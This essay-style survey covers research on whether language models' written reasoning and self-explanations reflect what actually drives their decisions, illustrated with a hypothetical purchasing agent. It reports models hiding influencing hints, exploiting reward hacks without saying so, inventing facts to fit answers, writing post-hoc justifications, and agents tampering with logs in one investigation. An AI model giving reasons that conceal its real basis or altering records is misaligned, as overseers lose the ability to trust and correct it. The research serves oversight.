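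### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planting method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, and that the written reasoning did not mention them. A commentary, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains why the design is informative although nobody edited the reasoning. The cases differ only in the biasing feature, which the reasoning never mentions. The reasoning is therefore roughly constant while the answers differ, so something other than the written reasoning must account for the difference.

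In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking log entry is not a sign that the model disclosed what influenced it. When training that rewards models for their results made them exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

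Someone could run the same test on the purchasing agent by adding to the folder a note that the purchasing manager would like supplier C to win. If the agent accepted B's bid without the note and rejected it with the note, but cited only delivery both times, the recorded reason would be incomplete at best. A complete log would contain the note, since it was part of the agent's input, but the note would be one of dozens of documents and the agent's reasoning would not mention it.

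Young repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, and the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The low rates found in 2025 therefore do not apply to all reasoning models, and a company would have to know the rate for its own model. Outsiders cannot run the test in this form on the current closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company releases the raw reasoning.

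How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the type of influence. When the hint was a suggestion such as "a professor thinks the answer is A", the models Young tested acknowledged it in only 53.9 per cent of cases. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If the purchasing agent behaved like this, its log would be least informative about the ordinary, well-meant nudges that a manager is most likely to give.

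Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in their answers in about 28.6 per cent. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. That seems stronger than the evidence supports, since a two-sentence answer leaves out most of what a page of reasoning contains. Either way, a company that stored only its agent's visible answers would have lost most of the acknowledgements.

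Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, describe cases in which a model's answer conflicts with its reasoning rather than just omitting part of it. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that its result was not among the options and put this down to a typing error or a miscalculation. It then told the user that, on the information provided, the correct option was A. Across the open models they tested, such mismatches became more common when they told the models to skip their reasoning or keep it within a token budget, which operators often do to save money.

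These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When researchers allow for several runs of each question, measured faithfulness rises steeply for the professor's suggestion and hardly at all for answers hidden in metadata. According to the paper, the rise is a sign that the professor's suggestion shapes the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes mentions it.

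This objection has some force. As Davidson noted of people, a stated reason is often one consideration among many. But how serious an omission is depends on what was left out. If the agent weighed B's price as well as its deliveries and wrote down only the deliveries, the log is a fair simplification. If the manager's note was decisive, a log that mentions only deliveries will mislead readers, even if every sentence in it is true.

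### Contradictions nobody planted

Models might behave oddly in these experiments because the experiments are odd, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted nothing in the prompts they used for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers, such as whether one place lies south of another and whether the second lies south of the first. A model that says no to both contradicts itself.

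Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned about hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful application to places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each piece of reasoning looks passable by itself, and the contradiction is visible only when someone compares the two.

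Arcuschin and colleagues gave fifteen leading models 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, favoured yes or no across that whole group of questions, and made errors in the direction it favoured. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84 per cent without extended reasoning and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, with a modest reasoning budget. In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts to suit its answer, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

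Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causation. Rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which may then lead it to different answers. However, they found signs of the lean towards yes or no in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They also warn against reading too much into low rates of contradiction. A model that never contradicts itself has met a necessary condition of faithfulness, but something it never mentions could still be influencing it consistently.

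A complete set of logs lets a reader compare the reasons an agent gave in different cases. If the agent wrote on 3 March that B's four late deliveries in twenty were unacceptable, and on 10 March that C's identical record was "normal for the sector", the reader has good grounds to doubt both statements. A reader with only the entry for B could not have found the inconsistency.

### Edited and shortened reasoning

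The other line of research alters a model's reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four did not affect the answer.

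The results varied greatly with the task. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, but on three sets of school-level science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer with shortened reasoning as with full reasoning, against how much of the reasoning they had kept, and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means that the reasoning never changed the answer. The algebra problems scored 0.44 and the easiest science questions 0.02. The model got 96 per cent of those science questions right with or without reasoning, so it rarely needed the reasoning to answer them.

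The researchers also introduced errors into the model's reasoning. One problem stated that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 partway through its reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and it chose 4.67 per cent. In this case the answer depended on the written reasoning. Broadly, planted errors changed the answer on the same tasks where cutting the reasoning short did.

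Another test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy. This suggests that the extra computing time writing allows doesn't help on its own. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, which suggests that models weren't hiding information in their choice of words. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones did. These results come from a 2023 model that wrote four sentences on average, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, though the method has held up better.

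Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. If B's late deliveries decided the matter while the model was reading, and it then wrote "four of twenty orders late", cutting that sentence would not change the decision, even though the sentence gave the real reason for it. Editing the text therefore shows whether the model needed the text, but not whether the consideration named there influenced the decision.

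Later designs are more careful. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a problem, has a separate program compute what answer should now follow, and checks whether the model gives that answer. As a control, it also makes an edit that preserves the meaning, since a model may change its answer just because its input was altered. An investigator who changed "four of twenty orders late" to "none late" in the agent's reasoning would likewise want to check what happens when "late" becomes "overdue".

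That design also scores every attempt, including those with wrong answers. By contrast, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts single steps and cuts off everything after them, follows the usual practice of keeping only problems that the model got right. This separates faithfulness from failure to solve the problem. But people rarely ask about past decisions that went well, so faithfulness rates from correct answers may not apply to the decisions they do ask about.

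Most of these measurements also concern whole responses, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* observes that they do not examine what particular steps contribute. A model's average on a type of question gives only odds for B's case, and nothing in a logged text shows whether it belongs to the faithful majority or the unfaithful minority. To find out, someone would have to run the model again and experiment on that particular decision.

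### When a model cannot do without writing

If models ignore their reasoning on easy questions, one would expect them to depend on it for hard ones. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this idea to respond to the hint experiments. METR accepts that reasoning omits things and examines whether it contains enough for developers to monitor their models.

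METR argued that the original hints were too simple. A model can take in "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is unsurprising. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided, each with one of 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and the model had to add a further number to the puzzle's solution to get the answer. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a model that gave the right answer had almost certainly used the clue.

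METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps. A model plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and METR was not sure that it had labelled those three correctly. A separate model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that had not.

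These figures rest on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which requires a model to show every major step but not, as the strict definition does, to acknowledge that it used a clue. In METR's invented example, a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because every step is shown, even though the model gives a false account of where the steps came from. That is reasonable for catching a model that cheats, but less satisfactory for learning an agent's reason, because the source of a consideration can be what is in dispute. A supplier, for example, would want to know whether "must deliver within ten days" came from the tender or from a competitor the manager favours.

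METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and worried that this might make them mention clues more often than they otherwise would. It tried to offset this by prompting models to hide their use of clues, and the results held up under these modest attempts.

METR's result supports trusting the purchasing agent's records more when the decision was complicated. If the agent had to convert currencies, add penalty clauses and compare twelve delivery schedules, it probably could not have reached its decision without writing the steps down, so the stored steps are good evidence of how it got there. But a model could reject a bid for lacking a delivery date just by reading the page, so the two or three sentences of reasoning it wrote would deserve the least trust.

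### Reasoning swapped between cases

Most of this research uses exam questions. Mouseli and Moayedi instead studied agents acting in a small simulated file system. The agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive and must never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background process switches a file's lock and announces which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history it can see, but only by combining several events.

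The experiment used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or issue it directly. When Qwen3-8B did not reason first, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule on locked files, compared with about 2 per cent when it did. The rate stayed low even when the software deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so the benefit came mostly from reasoning at the moment of action, not from keeping earlier reasoning. The benefit also depended on what the reasoning said about the current situation, since neither dots of the same length nor the model's reasoning about another situation had the same effect.

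One experiment tested whether the agent followed its reasoning or the facts. It used pairs of histories that were identical except that a file started out locked in one and unlocked in the other. The agent reasoned about each history separately, then acted after the two pieces of reasoning had been swapped. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

| State of the file | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
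|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Written for the locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Written for the unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Written for the locked file | at most 2 | at most 2 |

The agents acted on the reasoning and almost completely disregarded the history, which contained the file's correct state. Qwen3-8B did the same when the lock had changed since the start and it had to work out the current state. It moved a locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the swap in that harder version, going from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. So even two models from the same developer differ in how far their actions follow their written reasoning.

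This is the best evidence so far that an agent's written reasoning can help cause its actions. It is also evidence that the sentence that looks like the reason may not be the one that directly controls the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. They infer that the action follows the conclusions and plan in the text. If the same holds for the 3 March decision, changing "no guaranteed delivery date" to "delivery date guaranteed" might make no difference as long as the text still ended in "Reject".

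The swap also does not show where the conclusion came from. If the manager's note led the agent to write a paragraph against B, and that paragraph then led it to reject B, the agent acted on its reasoning, but the reasoning is still misleading. Mouseli and Moayedi concede that their interventions do not show how the model reaches its conclusions. Their environment is also small, and they transplanted text that the model had written for a different history, which does not happen in ordinary use.

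### Actions that the prompt already settles

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, reached a less encouraging result. They trained agents on examples of reasoning followed by an action, using simulated household tasks, science experiments and calls to software tools. At various stages of training, they had the agent choose its next action both with and without reasoning first. In the version without reasoning, they wrote the opening of the action for the agent, so it had to name an action at once.

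Reasoning helped at every stage, but training on reasoning also largely taught the agents to do the right thing without it. As training went on, the immediate actions improved as fast as the reasoned ones, and the two agreed more and more often. The gap between them stayed flat on unfamiliar tasks too, both in how often the agent succeeded and in how often GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, preferred the reasoned action.

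Liu and colleagues then replaced the agent's reasoning with a randomly chosen piece that supported a different action. As training progressed, the agent more often ignored the substitute and did what it would have done with no reasoning. They connect this to the length of an agent's prompt, which contains instructions, history and results and is usually much longer than the reasoning. When the model chose an action, nearly 80 per cent of its attention, the weighting by which it draws on earlier text, went to the prompt. They present this explanation as plausible but unproven, though it fits their finding that the two kinds of action did not converge much on tasks with short prompts.

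In the swap experiment, by contrast, agents followed whatever reasoning they received. The difference is probably that some tasks depend more on written reasoning than others. Qwen3-8B made many mistakes about locks unless it worked through the history in writing, whereas in a familiar household task the prompt often makes the next step obvious. METR's distinction between clues that a model can use only by reasoning in writing and clues that it can use without writing fits this explanation. An agent that has handled hundreds of bids and has a long file of instructions is closer to the household case, particularly if its developer trained it on purchasing.

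Suppose the agent would still have rejected B if it had been forced to decide without reasoning. Its three written sentences were then not needed for the decision, but delivery could still have been the reason. B's bid and delivery history were both in the prompt and could have influenced the decision directly. To separate the effect of delivery from that of price, someone would have to change the bid and have the agent decide again without reasoning.

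### Reasons written after the action

Many business systems have a field labelled "reason" next to each decision, and readers will assume that the reason came before the decision. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) shows how a system can routinely fill in that field after the decision. The paper studies whether a few hostile agents can sway a group of others, and the relevant figures come from an appendix on method.

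The agents, all running on the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, monitored security alerts and chose whether to escalate or dismiss each one. An agent wrote its answer and then a reason of at most one sentence. The experimenters drew the action at random instead of carrying out the written answer. They took the probabilities the model gave the two options at the point of decision, adjusted them by a standard formula, and used the results as the odds for the draw. If the text argues for dismissal and the model gives dismissal a probability of 60 per cent, the adjustment raises this to about 64 per cent. The draw will still produce an escalation in about 36 per cent of such cases, even though the written reason explains why the alert is harmless.

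In the part of the study in which agents could see one another's reasons, they made 92,874 such decisions. In 27.2 per cent of them, the sampled action contradicted the one the agent had argued for, and the system discarded the agent's reason. For 11.0 per cent of all decisions, it then told the model which action had been drawn and had it write a new reason to match, and for the remaining 16.2 per cent it left the reason empty. The model therefore wrote more than 10,000 reasons after a random draw had selected the action. Magistrali and Shani call these post-hoc justifications and state that a generated rationale is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

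These rates are specific to this experimental set-up, and an ordinary agent usually does what its text says it will do. But the designers wanted explicit probabilities and consistent-looking explanations, and the system produced both without deceiving anyone. The entries that other agents read contained the action and the reason but did not show whether the reason was original or regenerated. A replacement reason probably reads at least as well as an original, because the model wrote it to fit an action it had been given.

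Something similar could happen in a purchasing department. Suppose a budget rule overrides the agent's choice to accept B, and the form requires a reason, so the software prompts the model for one to explain "rejected". The model finds the vague delivery clause and writes "delivery risk". The log would then contain a sensible reason, dated 3 March and stored beside the decision, but the actual cause would be a rule that the model never considered.

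The prompt asked for the answer first, so even the 73 per cent of reasons that Magistrali and Shani's system left unchanged came after the answer. A language model writes from left to right, so words that follow the answer cannot have helped to produce it. They may still be accurate, just as a person can act first and correctly explain afterwards. It would therefore be useful for the company to record the order in which the model wrote the two fields, and whether any other software could change the decision between the two.

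### Who could have altered the record

The reliability of a complete record depends on how well it was protected from tampering. The surrounding program writes the action log, but employees and agents with broad permissions may be able to access the stored log. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred the motives of a group of agents from their transcripts, although agents had tampered with some of the records. Such records can still support conclusions, but investigators have to check who could have changed each part and whether an untouched part supports it.

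Chaduvula and colleagues regard an agent's written reasoning as a self-report. They recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call, result and change of state that followed, to show where the agent's actions differed from what it said. This comparison helps detect both tampering and ordinary error. If the agent wrote in its reasoning on 3 March that it had checked B's delivery history, but the action log contains no such query, either the reasoning is wrong or someone has removed a line from the log. If both contain the query, each makes the other more credible, provided the agent could not write to both.

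The comparison works for anything that leaves a trace outside the model, such as the delivery query, the four late orders and the time of the email. But the step from those four orders to the rejection took place inside the model, and the model wrote the only line in the log that describes it.

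## Can a language model look back at its own earlier reasons?

Suppose someone asks the purchasing agent at 9.10 on 3 March why it rejected supplier B three minutes earlier. The whole session is still in its context window. A human buyer would probably remember something of the decision beyond what she had written down, but according to a common sceptical view, the agent can't. Many APIs keep nothing between requests, so the customer's program resends the entire conversation each time. On this view, the model forgets its thought process at once and has only its own words to go on, like any other reader. It then makes up the kind of justification people write, because it learned from people's writing, and any match with what really happened is a coincidence.

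One reply is that a model computes the same things when it rereads the same words, so whatever it represented about B's deliveries at 9.07 should be there again at 9.10. Sceptics object that the old text is now in a different position and that the new question changes how the model reads everything before it. The design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, shows that both objections are mistaken. The sceptics' third objection, that a model has too few layers to rerun a whole computation and also describe it, is partly right. They also argue that training does not reward accurate explanations over humanlike ones.

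### What each token leaves behind

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has worked out at that point in the text. From the hidden state the layer computes three further lists, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. The key is a little like the label on a folder, and the value is like its contents. A later token compares its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the values:

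output for token *t* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ

Here *v*₁ is the value of the first token, and *w*₁ is larger when the query of token *t* more closely matches the first token's key. The output feeds into the hidden state of token *t*, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

Suppose a user tells the model to avoid late deliveries, and the model then reads the phrase "delivery date to be confirmed" in B's bid. The hidden state at "confirmed" can combine the two, so its value might carry something like "this is a problem", which is not part of the word's meaning. If someone later asks "Why did you reject B?", the model can draw on that value as it processes the question and writes its answer.

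The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. As *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, the model fills this cache both while it processes the prompt and while it generates its response. The cache is separate from the model's learned weights and grows in proportion to the length of the text. A service may also keep the entries for a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. If the service hasn't kept them, the model computes them again.

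Later tokens never change the cache entries of earlier ones. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a restriction known as causal masking. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), this restriction makes the cache possible. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally states that, at every layer, a token's hidden state stays the same whatever text follows it. The question at 9.10 therefore cannot change the states the model computed for the bid. The question comes at the end of the conversation, so the earlier tokens also keep their positions. If the same model rereads the same text from the beginning, it recomputes nearly the same states, with small differences from rounding. Any randomness in how the model chose its words makes no difference,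 because those words are now part of the text.

The worry about layers is more serious. The model computes each layer's keys and values from the hidden state that enters that layer, so if it worked something out at layer 40 of an earlier token, a later token can use it only in layers above 40. If the model decided against B near the top of the stack, it has few layers left in which to turn that step into an explanation. Whatever it computed in the last layer never enters the cache, except through the word it produced. The model therefore keeps a partial trace of its processing, and sceptics are wrong to say that it immediately loses all of it, though they may still be right that its explanations don't draw on that trace.

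### When the original text is gone

Judging from the mechanism, a model seems to have access to its past processing only while the original text remains in its context. None of the experiments described below tests this on an agent's account of its reasons. An operator could in principle save the cache, but providers keep it for a day at most, if OpenAI's limit is typical. Once the cache is deleted, the model can rebuild its earlier states only from the original text.

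A summary produces different states from the original text because its words are different. Even the same words produce different states if the text before them is removed. In *MEMENTO* (2026), researchers taught models to solve problems in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then stop consulting the block itself. The model still had access to the full block when it computed the cached entries for each summary. When the researchers discarded those entries and had the model reread the summaries without the blocks, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024 fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent. The wording of the summaries was identical, so the original entries must have contained information from the blocks that the wording did not.

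*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) found something similar with facts that change over time. A model may need a new deadline to plan its work and the old one to answer a question about an earlier agreement. On multi-step questions about the past, accuracy fell by 20 to 41 percentage points when the model rebuilt its states from the kept text. Compacting the existing states instead had little effect. Neither experiment tested whether a model could explain itself, but both suggest that rereading an edited record is a poor substitute for the original states.

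For the purchasing agent, the loss can begin within minutes. Some older models discard their reasoning after each turn, as the first section described. When such a model rereads its rejection email, it recomputes the states for the same text without the earlier reasoning, so the new cached entries carry nothing from that reasoning. Compaction then removes most of the original words too. In the October session, the model computes new states from "B rejected, delivery risk" and the text near it in the memory file, and these states can't contain more about 3 March than those words convey.

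### A word the model did not choose

A trace is useful only if the model consults it when it answers. To test this, a researcher has to alter the trace without changing the words and see whether the answer changes. The answer alone proves little, however thoughtful it sounds. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's description of the process behind its own "creative" writing is not a valid example of introspection. They do accept a minimal example, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of words.

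Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. A model's description of an internal state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. This influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate this last condition directly.

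One of his experiments, first published in 2025, concerns intentions. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

They were right, but they could have worked this out from the text alone, because "bread" was a strange response to the sentence. Lindsey therefore took a pattern of activity that represents bread and added it to the model's activity on the original sentence, which came before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied on something in its earlier internal states.

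Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and inserted words, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply disowned the word. Injecting the matching concept within a certain range of layers made the model disown the word less often. He also injected the concept of a different random word, to check whether the disturbance alone explained the change, and tested whether the model could still copy the sentence accurately, in case the injection had overwritten what it read. Injecting the concept later, on the words "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", did not have a similar effect, so it mattered that the concept was present before the word appeared, as an intention would be.

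The model accepted the word and also invented an explanation for why it had come to mind, when the concept was there only because Lindsey had put it there. In one of his two examples, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the "bread" example, it began an explanation, recognised that it was bizarre and retreated from it. Lindsey did not count such retreats as disowning the word, so some of the acceptances he recorded were half-hearted.

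This is only partly encouraging for the purchasing agent. In the earlier example, a budget rule overrides the agent's choice to accept B. With the session still in its context, the agent might be able to tell that it had not been about to reject B. But if it mistook the rejection for its own, it might also give a reason for it, and that reason might be as fictitious as the story about bread.

Lindsey writes that the introspective abilities in his experiments are highly unreliable and that failures remain the norm. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. He used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and models don't encounter injected concepts in ordinary use. The intention experiment is good evidence that a model can consult its earlier states, but it doesn't show how often models do so when nobody has interfered with them.

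### Swapping the plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. They wrote eight pairs of prompts on subjects such as food, sport and philosophers. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). In fifty attempts at each open prompt, the model's choices clustered on far fewer topics than those of the base model, the version before assistant training. They infer that the trained model settles on a topic before it writes its first word.

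The model then had to answer a prompt and report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When it had answered the open food prompt freely, it correctly reported that nobody had. G. and Lindsey then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's prompt with those from the haggis prompt. The visible text stayed the same, but the stored plan no longer fitted the answer, and the model reported that someone had written the opening for it. The swap produced this false report in all eight domains when it began at the right moment, and in five when it took effect from the start of the answer.

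They also ran the test in the opposite direction. They began the model's answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is", which the model normally identified as text it hadn't written. After they swapped in the cached entries from the haggis prompt, it no longer did. The swap suppressed detection in all five domains where a short inserted opening reliably triggered it. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four.

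The swap worked even when it took effect only after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare the stored plan with the answer when someone asks, rather than keep a running judgement of whether the words are its own. Ideally, the purchasing agent would do roughly the same at 9.10.

The model may have relied only on what the prompt says, since the cached entries for a prompt carry its content as well as any plan the model formed on reading it. After the swap, the model may in effect have read "Describe haggis" above an answer about pizza and concluded that something was wrong with the answer, as a person who hadn't written it could. The copying test in the "bread" experiment partly guards against this explanation, so the two experiments are more convincing together than the swap would be alone.

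The paper also bears on the sceptical claim that a chatbot can't tell whether it wrote the text in front of it. G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain about what would come next when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. But it worked through a different mechanism from the models' explicit reports and didn't feed into them. When G. and Lindsey isolated the part of the cache swap that acted on the model's representation of surprise, that part left the verdict unchanged.

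### Where an answer came from

Asking a model what it based an answer on comes closer to asking for a reason. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question. For example, a model answered "Paris" whether the document stated that the capital of France is Paris or described snow melting on the hills. When asked for its source, it named the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The researchers wanted to know how the model arrived at its answer about the source.

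When asked for its source, a model could look at the document again and check whether it supports the answer. To test this, the researchers changed or removed the document's cached entries after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. No report changed in any of the four models on this task. In one version, a model read a false document and answered "Tokyo", and the document was then replaced with one about Canada. The model could quote the new document correctly, but it still gave the document as the source of its answer.

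They then left the document unchanged and replaced the cached entries for the question and answer with those from another run. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, but the model had used a relevant document in only one of them. Every report in every model matched the run that the entries came from. A model with a supporting document in its context reported that it had answered from its own knowledge, and a model with an irrelevant document reported that it had used the document. So the report depended on information the model had stored while answering.

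In the two smaller models, the researchers also found directions in the cached values that separate the two kinds of report. Moving the values along these directions changed nearly all the reports, while random changes of the same size changed almost none. The researchers then told the model to rely on one source and, while it was answering, applied the same shift to work against that source. Between 51 and 85 per cent of the answers switched to the other source. The directions that control the report are therefore also connected with how the model chooses its answer, as one would hope if the report is to have any value as an explanation.

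This is the best evidence so far that a model can look back at the basis of something it has done, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are generally accurate. They kept only runs in which the original answer and report were the expected ones, so the experiment shows what changes a report but not how often reports are right. They also cannot tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or merely that a relevant document was available. This distinction is crucial for the purchasing agent, because B's delivery record was available whether or not it determined the agent's choice.

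The trace survived the removal of the document only because the researchers preserved the entries for the question and answer. When ordinary software clears an old tool result, it sends the shortened conversation back to the model. That text no longer matches the service's cache, so the service would have to recompute everything after the gap. If the software cleared B's delivery history this way, the states for the rejection email would be recomputed as though the agent had never seen that history. No one has tested whether the agent would then report a different basis for its decision, but the experiment gives some reason to expect that it would.

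### Noticing something without knowing what

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly whether something has altered their internal states. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. The web edition of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports no false alarms from any of the production models in 100 trials without an injection. But Lindsey continued the injection while the models were answering, so this experiment tests awareness of a present state more than access to a past one.

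Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect something in its cache that is absent from its earlier text. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model built its cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked whether the model had detected a thought in its previous message. The words of that message were fixed in advance, so the injection could not change them, and anything the model detected had to come from the cache.

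At first the model seemed to detect nothing. The average probability of a "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added text to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, against 0.8 per cent without one. Inside the model, a strong signal emerged in the later layers and weakened sharply in the last two or three, just before the output. An agent that denies having any access to its past states may therefore be wrong too.

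The result depended so heavily on wording that a company could hardly rely on this ability. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient often worked better than an accurate description of the experiment, and it worked best after a passage of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text instead reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injections also changed some answers to tricky questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

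Models' detection of injected concepts also seems rather unspecific. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Apples were also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes would probably be related to it, such as "butter" for "bread". Instead, they seem to have detected that something was odd and then guessed.

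The timing fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response, while correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words at one of the layers tested. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported an injection about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less. The drop was largest for injections in the middle or later layers. They suggest that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards talking about the concept, which would look like self-knowledge to an observer. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detecting an injection and identifying it rely on partly different circuits, and that the ability arises mostly in the later stages of training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

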